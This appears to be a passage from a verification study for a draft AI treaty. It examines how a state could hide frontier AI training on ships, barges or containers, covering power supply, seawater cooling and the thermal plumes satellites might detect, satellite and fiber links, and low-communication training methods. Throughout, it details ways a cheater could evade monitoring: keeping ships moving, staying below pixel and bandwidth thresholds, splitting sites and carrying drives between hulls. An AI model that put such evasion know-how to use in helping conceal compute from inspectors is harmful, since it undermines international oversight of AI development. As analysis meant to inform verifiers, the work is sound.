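*Pathways to a Low Carbon Future Floating Nuclear Power Data Center* presents a concept design by the classification society ABS for a nuclear data center on a barge. Its four reactors, each of 50 MW thermal, would together produce 70 MW of electricity, enough for about 72,000 H100e at the design's PUE of 1.15.

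The design would be of limited use to a state that wanted to compute at sea. ABS assumes the barge is docked at a pier, with fiber-optic cables, backup power and easy access for staff, all of which it considers much harder to provide offshore. The reactors could change their output by at most 10% of full power per minute. That is too slow to follow the swings in power demand during AI training, so the barge would also need batteries or another fast buffer.

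Several young companies want to build the reactors. Bluecore Energy, which started in January 2026, is working with the Port of Long Beach in California on nuclear barges for ports and data centers. Saltfoss Energy in Denmark is developing similar barges. *Offshore nuclear barges could power ports and data centers* (Blum, 2026) quotes an analyst who expects the technology to succeed but considers commercial use years away because regulations, supply chains and factories are not ready. Ocean Atomics announced $75 million in funding and a link with the US Navy in December (Walton, 2026, *Ocean Atomics Attracts $75M in Capital and Links up with US Navy*), but it has yet to develop its reactor.

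If nuclear merchant ships became common, a compute ship could go two or three years between refuelings, and its reactor would no longer be unusual. The ship would still need a nuclear license, or a state willing to let it operate without one, and nuclear inspectors would have their own reasons to track its fuel.

### Where power becomes the limit

On land, power probably becomes the main obstacle to a hidden mobile site somewhere between 10 and 50 MW. A 10 MW site needs about two diesel trucks a day, as many as plenty of ordinary businesses receive, while a 50 MW site needs nine, plus large tanks and generators that have to move with the containers. Data centers also start to be reliably recognizable in satellite images at around 10 MW, and analysts could use the fuel traffic to check a suspicious image.

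A ship can supply much more power before fuel becomes the limit. At 200 MW, one LNG cargo lasts more than three months, and 11 of the largest ship engines could generate the electricity. Such a ship would be hard to build, but a state could refuel it four times a year. At 1,000 MW, it would need 18 LNG cargoes a year and 55 engines, or 16 floating nuclear plants like the Akademik Lomonosov. Power is therefore likely to become the main limit at sea at several hundred megawatts in one place. Below that, a cheater would probably find it harder to get the chips and keep them working than to power them.

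Splitting a 1,000 MW project into twenty 50 MW sites would make each one less conspicuous, but the project would need the same total amount of fuel, and analysts would have twenty supply routes to find. Better chips would help the cheater more. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chip performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 50 MW site that now supports 59,000 H100e would support about 150,000 in two years without using more fuel.

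## Cooling with seawater and the heat it leaves behind

A floating data center cooled with seawater lacks the outdoor machinery that analysts use to recognize data centers on land, but it releases most of its heat into the sea, which warms the water around the hull. Whether a satellite can detect this warm water depends on the amount of heat, the depth of the outlet and, above all, whether the hull is moving.

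### From the chip to the sea

Inside the hull, as in a container, coolant carries the chips' heat to a second loop of liquid. That loop runs to another heat exchanger rather than to outdoor coolers with fans. The exchanger is usually a stack of thin titanium plates, with the loop's liquid on one side of each plate and seawater on the other. Pumps draw seawater in through openings below the waterline, push it past the plates once and return it to the sea a few degrees warmer.

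Some designs leave out the second loop. The underwater data center off Hainan pumps seawater through radiators on the server racks, as Microsoft's full-size test module did, according to *China is commercializing energy-efficient underwater data centers*, a commentary from the German research institute MERICS. This saves equipment but brings corrosive water within centimeters of the electronics.

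Removing 50 MW of heat with a 10°C rise in temperature takes about 4,100 cubic meters of air a second but only 1.2 cubic meters of seawater, so the vessel needs pumps instead of fans. It also doesn't need most of the chillers, because liquid-cooled AI servers can run on coolant warmer than almost any sea. The air-cooled equipment may still need chillers in the tropics, but those chillers can sit below deck and release their heat into seawater.

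A vessel cooled by seawater has no fans for analysts to count. It also lacks the hot rooftop equipment that stands out in thermal images of sites on land, such as SatVu's images of the Texas bitcoin mine. The only comparable heat source on deck may be the funnels of its generators.

### How much seawater it takes

The heat that a flow of water removes is

Q = m × c × ΔT

Here Q is the heat in watts, m is the mass of water flowing per second, c is the heat needed to warm one kilogram by one degree (about 4,000 joules for seawater), and ΔT is the rise in temperature. Removing 50 MW with a 5°C rise takes 50,000,000 ÷ (4,000 × 5) = 2,500 kilograms, or 2.5 tonnes, of seawater a second.

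The operator can choose a large flow that warms slightly or a small flow that warms a lot. The table shows the choices for 50 MW of heat, assuming water moves through the pipe at 2 meters a second and the pumps are 75% efficient and work against one atmosphere of pressure.

| Temperature rise | Seawater per second | Pipe diameter | Pump power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 6.3 tonnes | 2.0 m | 810 kW |
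| 5°C | 2.5 tonnes | 1.2 m | 330 kW |
| 10°C | 1.3 tonnes | 0.9 m | 160 kW |
| 15°C | 0.8 tonnes | 0.7 m | 110 kW |

Pumping even the largest of these flows takes less than 2% of the power the chips use. A 1,000 MW floating data center would need 50 tonnes of seawater a second if the water warmed by 5°C. *Quantifying Thermal Discharges from Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) gives a somewhat smaller flow, 41.4 cubic meters a second warmed by 9°C, for a nuclear unit producing 1,000 MW of electricity.

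Power ships already handle flows of this kind. Breetzke, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *Gas to Power Project*, assessed a plan to moor two Karpowership vessels in the South African port of Richards Bay. At their full output of 540 MW, the ships would together discharge 8.49 cubic meters of seawater a second, 10°C to 15°C warmer than they took it in. Applying the formula to each listed outlet gives a total of about 445 MW of heat, almost nine times the amount in the table. Cooling 50 MW of computers is therefore well within what shipbuilders know how to do.

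### Fouling, corrosion and discharge limits

Seawater cooling needs more upkeep than a closed loop. Slime, barnacles and mussels grow on the plates and in the pipes, where they slow the flow and insulate the metal. Microsoft lists this growth, called biofouling, among the problems its first underwater prototype had to withstand. Ships usually control it with chlorine or copper, and a ship at rest needs more of either because organisms settle more easily in still water. Titanium resists corrosion well, but pumps, valves and joints made of cheaper metals need regular replacement.

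The intakes also need screens to keep out fish, seaweed and jellyfish. A blocked screen can stop the cooling within seconds, so a careful operator would install at least two intakes and a spare heat exchanger. This is routine work for a ship's engineers and is unlikely to stop a state from running a cluster for months.

Environmental rules matter more to commercial barges. In the type of coastal zone around China's Haiyang nuclear plant, human activity may not warm the sea by more than 4°C outside a designated mixing zone. *Quantifying Thermal Discharges* found that the plant exceeded that limit in winter over about 0.35 square kilometers. An operator can comply more easily by pumping more water, or by releasing it at depth so that it mixes faster.

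Discharge permit applications are useful to a verifier, who can calculate the heat from the flow and the temperature rise, as with the Richards Bay figures. A data center at a foreign quay would probably have to disclose both. But a state could exempt its own ships, and a ship on the high seas needs no coastal permit.

### Heat from the generators

A hull with 50 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.1 turns 55 MW of electricity into heat. If the electricity comes from shore, that is all the heat the hull releases. If the hull has its own engines and they are 50% efficient, they burn 110 MW of fuel and produce another 55 MW of waste heat. In a large ship engine, roughly half of the waste heat leaves in the exhaust and most of the rest goes into cooling water, so about 80 MW would enter the sea and 28 MW would go up the funnels.

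Operators can shift heat from the funnels to the sea. On the Richards Bay ships, engine exhaust would make steam for extra turbines, which would raise efficiency and cool the exhaust. Seawater would then condense the steam and carry away its remaining heat.

A nuclear hull has no exhaust, but it puts about three times as much heat into the sea as the hull with engines. At the 23% efficiency of the Akademik Lomonosov, Russia's floating power plant, supplying 55 MW of electricity takes about 236 MW of reactor heat, all of which ends up in the sea.

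### Where the warm water goes

Thermal satellites measure infrared radiation from the top fraction of a millimeter of the sea, so they cannot detect warm water even a few centimeters down unless it reaches the surface.

The heated water usually stays at the surface because warm water is lighter than cold. *Cooling Water Dispersion* (1980), a study of a gas plant's outlet, describes the usual sequence. Near the outlet, the hot water floats in a layer on top of the cooler sea. Currents then carry the layer up and down the coast while it mixes with the surrounding water, until its edges become indistinct.

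Salt can make warm discharge sink. In a computer model of the *Hamriyah 1800 MW CCGT Power Plant*, the warm discharge mixed with the salty waste of a large desalination plant. The mixture sank to the bottom of the port and flowed out to sea along the approach channel, where no thermal satellite could detect it. A ship making its own fresh water would not produce enough brine to have this effect. Water 5°C warmer than its surroundings needs almost 2 extra grams of salt per kilogram to stop it rising, and Breetzke and colleagues put the brine from the power ships at less than 1% of their total outflow.

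The depth of the outlet matters more. Water released at the surface can stay there as a thin warm layer, whereas water from a deep outlet mixes with colder water as it rises. The outlets at Richards Bay would be 8 meters down. The project's consultants predicted that water released at that depth or deeper would cool enough to meet South African and World Bank guidelines within about 300 meters, according to *Hot gases, heated seawater and wonky figures point to environmental dangers* (Carnie, 2021). They based this prediction on computer models that covered only two months of the year in each harbor. Karpowership does not appear to have given them any monitoring reports from harbors where its ships already operate.

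The surface warming from two coal plants in Xiangshan Harbor, China, varies with the tide. Their outlets are above the water on the ebb tide and submerged on the flood tide, when the current is also faster. For one plant, *Temporal and Spatial Characteristics of Thermal Discharge of Xiangshan Harbor* (2025) reports a warmed area of 35 square kilometers on a weak ebb tide but only 0.53 square kilometers on a strong flood tide. An analyst who had only the flood-tide image could easily have concluded that the plant was barely running. Because the outlet's depth and the current changed together, the measurements cannot separate their effects.

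### What satellites have detected

The best evidence on detection comes from power stations, which release far more heat than a 50 MW hull. *Coastal Tidal Effects on Industrial Thermal Plumes in Satellite Imagery* (Faulkner, Bulgin and Merchant, 2019) examined two nuclear sites on the British coast, Heysham and Sizewell, using two satellite instruments with thermal pixels 90 and 100 meters across. The study counted a pixel as part of a plume, the body of warm water from an outlet, if it was more than 1.5°C warmer than the open water offshore. A lower threshold would have picked up instrument errors and shallow water warmed by the sun. The study also discarded isolated groups of one or two warm pixels as noise.

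With these rules, they found plumes between 3.5 and 10 kilometers long. But clouds and infrequent satellite passes left them with an average of nine usable images a year for each site, which they considered too few for daily monitoring. They also knew where the outlets were, and when an image contained several warm patches, they kept the one nearest the power station. Someone searching for an undeclared ship would not have a known location to work from.

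The Haiyang study covers two reactors. Over several years, 33 square kilometers of sea were more than 1°C warmer than normal at some point in summer, and 19 at some point in winter. These figures combine the plumes from many images, so a single image would usually show a smaller area. At Xiangshan, only about half a square kilometer was more than 2°C warmer on average.

We can scale these results down with the heat-flow formula. Suppose that a current carries the warm water away from a stationary hull in a surface layer of even thickness. The plume's width is then

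Width = heat ÷ (4.1 × warming × layer thickness × current speed)

The heat is in megawatts, and 4.1 is the number of megajoules needed to warm a cubic meter of seawater by 1°C. The table is for a layer 1 meter thick, a slow current of 0.1 meters a second and the 1.5°C threshold that Faulkner and colleagues used.

| Source | Heat into the sea | Plume width | 100 m pixels across | 3.5 m pixels across |
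|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW barge on shore power | 1.1 MW | 2 m | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 50 MW barge on shore power | 55 MW | 89 m | 0.9 | 26 |
| 50 MW hull with engines | 80 MW | 130 m | 1.3 | 37 |
| 50 MW hull with a reactor | 236 MW | 380 m | 3.8 | 110 |
| Two Richards Bay power ships | 445 MW | 720 m | 7.2 | 210 |

These widths are inferred and probably too large. For Sizewell, which releases around 2,200 MW of heat, the formula gives a width of 3.6 kilometers, but Faulkner and colleagues observed a maximum of about 2 kilometers there, when currents were weak. A layer twice as thick or a current twice as fast would halve the width, and water from a deep outlet might never warm the surface by 1.5°C.

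At a resolution of 100 meters, a 50 MW hull is therefore at or below the limit of detection even in favorable conditions. A plume must be about two pixels wide to guarantee that it fills one completely, and a partly filled pixel shows weaker contrast. A nuclear hull with the same computing capacity would probably be detectable in calm, clear weather.

A sensor with pixels a few meters across should do much better. SatVu's first satellite had a resolution of 3.5 meters. The company's *COP30 exposed the gaps in climate observation. Thermal intelligence fills them* (2025) includes an image of warm water entering the sea from the Kori nuclear plant in South Korea. It gives no temperature or area for the warm water, and Kori releases many times more heat than a 50 MW hull. The image shows that the method works on a large, known source, but not how small a source it could detect.

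Such images are becoming more common. SatVu's second satellite, HotSat-2, began commercial operations in June 2026, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). SatVu released the first images from HotSat-3 in December, according to SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026), and plans a fleet of eight. Hydrosat (2026) has announced its own thermal satellites, meant to cover wide areas every day. None of these satellites can measure the sea's temperature through cloud, but having more of them raises the chance that one passes over when the sky is clear. The sharpest sensors also cover little ocean in each image, so analysts would need a reason to point one at a particular ship.

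No published test appears to have measured the plume of a floating or underwater data center. Microsoft's summary of Project Natick gives no temperatures for the water around its modules, and MERICS describes the effects of the Chinese modules on marine life as understudied. A verifier could approximate such a test by taking thermal images of anchored power ships while their operators report their electricity output.

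### Heat from the funnels

At high resolution, exhaust is easier to detect than warm water because it is much hotter. HotSat-2 measures mid-wave infrared, where hot objects stand out strongly. Suppose the ship's exhaust pipes have a total opening of 5 square meters and inner walls at 300°C. If a satellite directly overhead captured them in one 3.5-meter pixel, that pixel would be nearly 200 times as bright as the surrounding sea. Recovering heat from the exhaust might lower the walls to 180°C, but the pixel would still be about 35 times as bright as the sea.

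In a 100-meter pixel, at the longer wavelengths that Faulkner and colleagues used, the same 300°C openings would raise the apparent temperature by only about 0.3°C, well below the team's threshold. A satellite viewing from an angle would also miss the inner walls and record only the cooler outside of the funnel.

SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) offers some evidence that thermal images can reveal whether industrial equipment is running. HotSat-2 recorded heat from a Cuban refinery two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude. It also took a night image of an Australian gas plant that SatVu judged to be running at half capacity. Neither site is a ship, but an analyst studying a suspicious vessel would also want to know whether large machines are running inside it.

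### The same heat from ordinary ships

A large container ship that burns 200 tonnes of fuel a day uses about 95 MW of fuel energy. If half of that turns the propeller, about 24 MW leaves through the funnel and a little over 20 MW goes into cooling water. A 50 MW compute ship would release slightly more heat through its funnel, 28 MW, but about four times as much into the sea as the container ship, because the electricity that runs its chips becomes heat on board.

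The difference in how much the two ships warm the water is much larger, because the container ship is moving. At 20 knots, it spreads its heat along more than 10 meters of sea every second. If that heat mixed through a band 50 meters wide and 10 meters deep, it would warm the water by about a thousandth of a degree. An anchored compute ship in a current of 0.1 meters a second would warm the same band by 0.4°C, nearly 400 times as much. That is still below the 1.5°C threshold, so a satellite would detect the plume only if most of the heat stayed close to the surface.

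If the anchored ship sailed at even a slow 5 knots, the warming would fall to about 0.015°C, which no thermal satellite could distinguish from natural variation. Warm water is therefore a possible clue for finding a moored or anchored ship, but almost useless for finding one that keeps moving. The moving ship's funnel would still be hot, but every large ship under way has a hot funnel.

Most merchant ships at rest run only generators of a few megawatts, so a motionless ship with tens of megawatts of exhaust heat would be unusual. Power ships, cruise ships and floating oil and gas plants are innocent exceptions, but analysts can usually recognize them by a power line to shore, rows of cabins or a known gas field nearby. A compute ship that drew its electricity from shore or from a vessel alongside would be harder to pick out, because it would have a cold funnel or none at all, and the only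 heat to find would be in the water.

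## Network links between hulls, containers and shore

A state that needs more computing than one hull or container site can hold has to connect several. Conventional training would be far too slow over a ship's satellite connection, which carries data thousands of times more slowly than the links between chips in a data center. Since 2023, however, researchers have developed training methods that need much less communication, so slow links are now a weaker barrier.

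### Three ways to divide a training run

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how to adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) and adjust them. All the chips need the new values before the next step, so they have to update each other several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains.

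In data parallelism, each group of chips has a full copy of the model and processes different text. The groups average their adjustments to the model after every step. In pipeline parallelism, each group has only some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next group. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the calculations inside a single layer and have to combine their results before the next layer can start.

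Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, derived formulas for the traffic. If a state split a run between two hulls, each hull would have to receive this much in every step:

Data parallelism: N numbers

Pipeline parallelism: b × d numbers

Tensor parallelism: 2 × L × b × d numbers

N is the number of parameters, b is the number of tokens (word fragments) in a batch, L is the number of layers, and d is the model's width (how many numbers represent each token between layers). The table applies the formulas to a model with one trillion parameters, 122 layers and a width of 32,000, at two bytes per number. The batch is 63 million tokens, the maximum for DeepSeek's V3 model according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

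| Method | Traffic into each hull per step | Time at 100 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 16 terabits | 2.7 minutes |
| Pipeline parallelism | 32 terabits | 5.4 minutes |
| Tensor parallelism | 7,900 terabits | 22 hours |

Engineers therefore use tensor parallelism only inside a server, where links carry hundreds of gigabytes a second. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) write in *Agora* that pipeline parallelism usually runs between servers, at tens of gigabytes a second, and data parallelism covers the rest of the cluster. Only data and pipeline parallelism are realistic between hulls.

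A training run inside one hull needs no outside link. The crew could load the training text in port, since 15 trillion tokens take about 60 terabytes. A finished trillion-parameter model would be 2 terabytes, which fits on one drive. Training it on those tokens would take roughly 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP if every parameter were active for every token. A single 50 MW hull could do this in less than three weeks at half its peak 8-bit speed. Links between hulls matter only to a state that wants to train something larger, finish sooner or use smaller hulls.

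### One exchange at different speeds

A trillion parameters at two bytes each come to 16 terabits. Dividing that by a link's speed gives the time for one exchange between two hulls that use data parallelism. With many hulls, each would have to receive nearly twice as much data.

Satellite internet terminals for ships typically offer 100 to 300 Mbit/s for downloads but only 10 to 40 Mbit/s for uploads. A ship can combine several terminals, and gigabit services are starting to appear. Hulls sailing close together could use a direct link instead. On land, commercial laser terminals carry 10 to 20 Gbit/s over up to about 20 kilometers in clear air, and high-frequency radio dishes carry 1 to 10 Gbit/s over several kilometers. At sea, the terminals would have to stay pointed at each other while both decks moved, and fog would interrupt the laser. The Earth's curvature would also block the line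 of sight between two terminals 25 meters above the water if they were more than about 36 kilometers apart.

A moored hull can use fiber. One pair of fibers can carry 64 channels of 800 Gbit/s each, or 51.2 Tbit/s in total, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*

The last column of the table assumes 235,000 steps with an exchange after each, as many as Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek's V3.

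| Link | Speed | One exchange | Whole conventional run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite, upload | 20 Mbit/s | 9 days | 6,000 years |
| Satellite, download | 200 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 600 years |
| Gigabit satellite or radio | 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 120 years |
| Laser between ships | 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 12 years |
| Leased fiber | 100 Gbit/s | 2.7 minutes | 14 months |
| Dedicated fiber pair | 51.2 Tbit/s | 0.3 seconds | 20 hours |

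Only the dedicated fiber is fast enough for a conventional run of this size. Juniper's *Training over 50km 800GE links with PTX routers* (2025) describes a test in which a training job on just four chips, two at each site, could send up to 800 Gbit/s in each direction.

Distance is a much smaller problem. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters in two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart and kept more than 96% of the speed it had achieved with a similar number of chips in one. Epoch AI worked out a plan for a 10 GW training run across 23 American sites, connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel that far, and the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers. A row of barges with fiber connections could therefore train a model together, and so could containers at several fixed sites.

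### Training with fewer exchanges

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the best-known method for slow links. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, reduced the number of exchanges by letting each group of chips work alone for hundreds of steps:

1. Every group starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each group trains its copy for H steps on its own share of the text.
3. Each group subtracts its new parameters from the old ones and sends the difference.
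4. The groups average these differences and use the average to update the shared model.
5. Every group receives the updated model, and the cycle starts again.

The update in step 4 also takes earlier updates into account. Douillard and colleagues found that this worked much better than plain averaging. With eight groups and 500 steps between exchanges, the method needed 500 times less communication than conventional data parallelism and produced a slightly better model for the same amount of computing. But the models had only 60 to 400 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as the model in the example above.

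Later methods also made each exchange smaller and less disruptive. Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments and exchanges them one after another while the chips keep training. Every group normally has to wait for the slowest, which would be a problem for ships that lose their links in bad weather. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes this wait by using a central program to merge the updates from whichever groups are reachable. A group that drops out can rejoin later.

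*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reported in April 2026 that Google had used this method to train a 12-billion-parameter model in four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 Gbit/s, compared with 198 Gbit/s for conventional training. Models trained in the two ways scored almost the same on benchmarks, averaging 64.1% and 64.4%.

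As of March 2026, the largest training run over ordinary internet connections was *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). It trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens, using up to 20 groups of at least eight Nvidia B200 chips at a time. After every 30 steps, each group sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes to the model's parameters, rounded to two bits each, and stored the rest to add to later updates. This made each exchange 146 times smaller than sending every change at 32 bits.

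The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data center on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. The finished model did worse than LLaMA-2-70B on several other tests, such as HellaSwag, where it scored 80.6% against 84.3%. The comparison is loose because the training data differed and LLaMA-2 dates from 2023.

Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange took 70 seconds on average after 20 minutes of training, with uploads limited to 110 Mbit/s and downloads to 500 Mbit/s. If those limits applied to a whole group, each exchange would have taken much longer. At the stated compression, each update is about 16 gigabits, so uploading it would take more than two minutes and downloading 19 others would take about ten. The limits may have applied to each chip, or the connections may have been faster. Even with the longer exchanges,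 the chips would have spent over 60% of the run training.

In July 2026, Avraham and colleagues published a test of pipeline parallelism over the internet. They divided a model with 8.6 billion parameters into seven stages and compressed the traffic between stages about a hundredfold. Over 40 days, 330 contributors, most with consumer chips, joined and left as they liked. The system was 63% as efficient as a cluster of H100s in one place, and the model was nearly as good as a conventionally trained version. Because no participant needs to hold the whole model, this method suits hulls or containers with little memory.

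Covenant-72B used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and the run by Avraham and colleagues used about 3 × 10²². Both runs were above the MIRI draft treaty's approval threshold of 10²² FLOP but below its ban at 10²⁴.

### What the new methods would do for two hulls

The next table uses the trillion-parameter model and the two hulls again. One column is for an uncompressed exchange every 500 steps, as in the original DiLoCo, for a total of 470 exchanges. The other is for a compressed exchange every 30 steps, as in Covenant-72B, for a total of about 7,800 exchanges of 219 gigabits each.

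| Speed | DiLoCo, every 500 steps | Compressed, every 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Mbit/s | 12 years | 2.7 years |
| 200 Mbit/s | 14 months | 99 days |
| 1 Gbit/s | 87 days | 20 days |
| 10 Gbit/s | 9 days | 2 days |
| 100 Gbit/s | 21 hours | 5 hours |

Two 50 MW hulls would need about nine days for the computing. At 10 Gbit/s the compressed exchanges would fit easily within that time, so two ships with a reliable laser link could work together well. At 200 Mbit/s in both directions, communication would take 99 days, so with these settings, linking large hulls by ordinary satellite service would be far slower than doing the whole run on one hull. If the hulls sent compressed updates only every 500 steps, the downloads would take six days at 200 Mbit/s, but the uploads would still take about 60 days at 20 Mbit/s. Less frequent exchanges also tend to produce a worse model.

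Smaller hulls could use slower links because they take longer to do the same computing. Two 1 MW hulls would need more than a year for this run, so 99 days of communication could take place while they compute.

All these times are extrapolations. Nobody has published a test of low-communication training at a trillion parameters or between ships. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces computing more than network traffic. Training them would need faster links to keep the chips busy.

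### Epoch AI's case that bandwidth is not the limit

Epoch AI reviewed the research in December 2025 and concluded that training over the internet is probably feasible at the scale of the largest current models. It estimated that combining existing methods would allow runs with far more computing than INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the American company Prime Intellect trained this way in 2024. INTELLECT-1 used only two techniques, exchanging data once every 100 steps and sending it as 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI also warned that many of the methods were untested at scale or in combination.

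Adding sites makes training less efficient. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight lowers model quality as much as dividing the computing by 1.5. If that trend continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as one site to produce an equally good model. By the same rule, a fleet of 20 hulls would need about 1.8 times as much, and the fuel to run it, so a cheater would do better with a few large hulls than with many small ones. Google got nearly equal benchmark scores with Decoupled DiLoCo, which is more encouraging for a cheater, but a difference of 0.3 percentage points could still correspond to a sizable difference in computing.

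Epoch AI was optimistic about bandwidth but doubted that internet projects would catch up with the frontier this decade, because volunteers and small companies might not gather enough chips. The largest such runs then used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest conventional ones, although they were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes these community projects from large companies that connect their own clusters. A cheating state would be more like a large company because it would own its chips and would not have to attract volunteers, but it would have to acquire all the chips in secret.

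### Why MIRI added a memory limit

MIRI originally used a bandwidth limit to distinguish harmless chips from a cluster that could train a dangerous model. It chose 25 Gbit/s because that is slower than the links inside AI clusters but faster than almost any internet connection outside data centers. A cheater can stay below this limit by using low-communication training. At 25 Gbit/s, the 470 uncompressed exchanges in the example would take only three and a half days.

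The draft already banned such runs, regardless of link speed, but the ban would have been hard to enforce. A state could spread thousands of chips over sites that were each too small to register. If inspectors found one, the state could deny that it was part of anything larger.

In April 2026, MIRI described a simulator built to examine this threat. It simulates networks with many sites, including ones where sites exchange data within local groups or each hold part of a model. It predicts the quality of the trained models by extrapolating from published experiments to larger runs that nobody has tried. Based on the results, MIRI changed the draft to cover any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI found that this change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and force the cheater to use five times as many sites.

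Memory matters because some chips have a lot of it relative to their speed. Nvidia's H20, a slower chip made for the Chinese market, has 96 GB. A cheater could put 107 H20s in one site without exceeding 16 H100e of computing capacity, giving the site about 10,000 GB of memory for a large model. The new limit allows only 13 H20s per site, so each site has to work on a smaller part of the model, or the cheater has to train a smaller model.

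According to MIRI, such a network would need tens of thousands of sites, and any of the technicians visiting each site for setup and repairs could report it. The direction of the effect is more certain than the exact multipliers, because the simulator covers scales far beyond those of the experiments it relies on.

The memory limit makes little difference to the facilities in this reference, except the smallest containers. A hull with 10,000 H100e already exceeds the original limit more than 600 times over, and each group of eight B200s in the Covenant-72B run slightly exceeds it. The memory limit would matter if a state spread its chips across thousands of ordinary ships, with a dozen or so on each, and each ship would need a satellite link.

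### Reinforcement learning over slow links

Reinforcement learning tolerates slow links better than the training described so far. This stage usually follows training on large amounts of text. The model makes many attempts at problems such as mathematics questions, a program scores the attempts, and the chips adjust the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. Most of the chips can generate attempts while a smaller group updates the model.

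The chips that generate attempts do not need to exchange anything with each other. They can also use a model that is often two to five updates old, so they can keep working while the next version is being sent. In the largest run of this kind over the internet, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, more than 800 sites generated attempts for a model with 32 billion parameters, according to Epoch AI. The generating chips did four times as much computing as the chips that updated the model.

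This division suits a ship because satellite links are much faster for downloads than for uploads. The ship would download each new version of the model and send back only text. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes, so a 20 Mbit/s upload could carry about 60 attempts a second. A faulty chip would also ruin only a few attempts instead of halting the whole run.

The downloads would still limit the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes 43 minutes to download at 200 Mbit/s, but a trillion-parameter model takes 22 hours. If the main group updated the model every 20 minutes, the larger model would be more than 60 updates out of date when it arrived. Keeping the delay to five updates would require a link of about 2.7 Gbit/s, unless the main group sent only compressed changes.

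Reinforcement learning also needs a capable model to start from. A state could use one it trained before the agreement or one a company had already released publicly. It could then keep the computers that update the model in one well-hidden place and use ships only to generate attempts. These ships would be harder to identify as part of a training run, because generating attempts looks much like running a finished model for customers.

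### Which links give a site away

The amount and direction of a ship's satellite traffic are more useful evidence of AI training than whether it has any traffic at all. A single hull can train a model without any link, and merchant ships use satellite links every day. With the compressed method, each hull in the example would upload about 214 terabytes over the run, or about 2 terabytes a day if spread over 100 days. That is far more than a cargo ship's crew normally sends. Encryption hides the content of the traffic but not its volume. A commercial satellite operator would have records of the volume and the ship's position, though a state with its own satellites could keep such records to itself.

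A satellite terminal also emits radio waves, which other states can use to locate a ship. A radio link between two ships can reveal their location too, especially to a nearby listener, because even a narrow beam leaks some energy to the sides. A laser link emits no radio waves, and a listener outside its beam would pick up very little. But the two ships would have to stay within about 36 kilometers of each other for weeks, with clear air between them. Satellites could observe the ships staying close together even if they couldn't detect the beam.

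Fiber emits nothing that a distant sensor could detect. The main signature is the construction work, which involves digging a trench or laying a cable on the seabed. Many ports already have fiber, though, so a barge at a quay could connect without new construction outside the port. Containers in the same yard need only short cables, covered or buried. For containers at separate sites, the state could rent lines from a telephone company, but the company's records would show heavy traffic between places with no obvious reason to exchange it. Inspectors at one site might also trace its connections to the others, although MIRI expects a cheater to disguise them with misleading traffic.

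A crew could avoid both radio and cables by carrying drives between ships by boat. A boat that delivered 2 terabytes in an hour would match a 4.4 Gbit/s link, which is faster than most satellite connections. But with an exchange every 500 steps, the two ships in the example would need to meet 470 times, and anyone watching either ship could notice any of those meetings.

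## How many hulls or containers a frontier training run would need

Six floating data centers like the ones Samsung plans for Texas could match the largest training run with a published estimate in late 2026, if together they worked as well as a single data center on land. A state willing to train for longer could manage with two, while a state with slow links between them and no way to make repairs might need eleven. In either case, the state would first have to get hundreds of thousands of chips that no inspector knew about, or at least a large part of that number.

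### The sizing formula

The computing in a training run is the product of four numbers:

Training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves in useful calculations. It falls below 100% mostly because chips spend time waiting for data. For 100,000 H100e running for 100 days at 35% utilization, the formula gives 100,000 × 990 trillion FLOP per second × 0.35 × 8.64 million seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The cluster would draw 85 MW of IT power, so two 50 MW hulls would hold it.

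This speed assumption is cautious. Scher and colleagues assume half of peak 8-bit speed for their treaty, which is nearly three times as fast. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) uses a speed in between, based on 40% utilization and 8-bit calculations.

Berg and Ho name xAI's Grok 3 as the largest training run known in mid-2025, at around 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The New York Times estimated nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, and Parekh (2026) repeats that figure in *AI*. That is only about 2.5 times as much as Grok 3, whereas the computing used to train notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). A company may therefore have trained a larger model without anyone publishing an estimate. In 100 days, Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in Epoch AI's database, could do more than three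 times the computing that GPT-6 Astra needed.

The table applies the formula to 100-day runs at 0.85 kW per H100e and rounds up to whole hulls and whole 1.5 MW containers.

| Run | FLOP | H100e | IT power | 50 MW hulls | 200 MW hulls | Computing containers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
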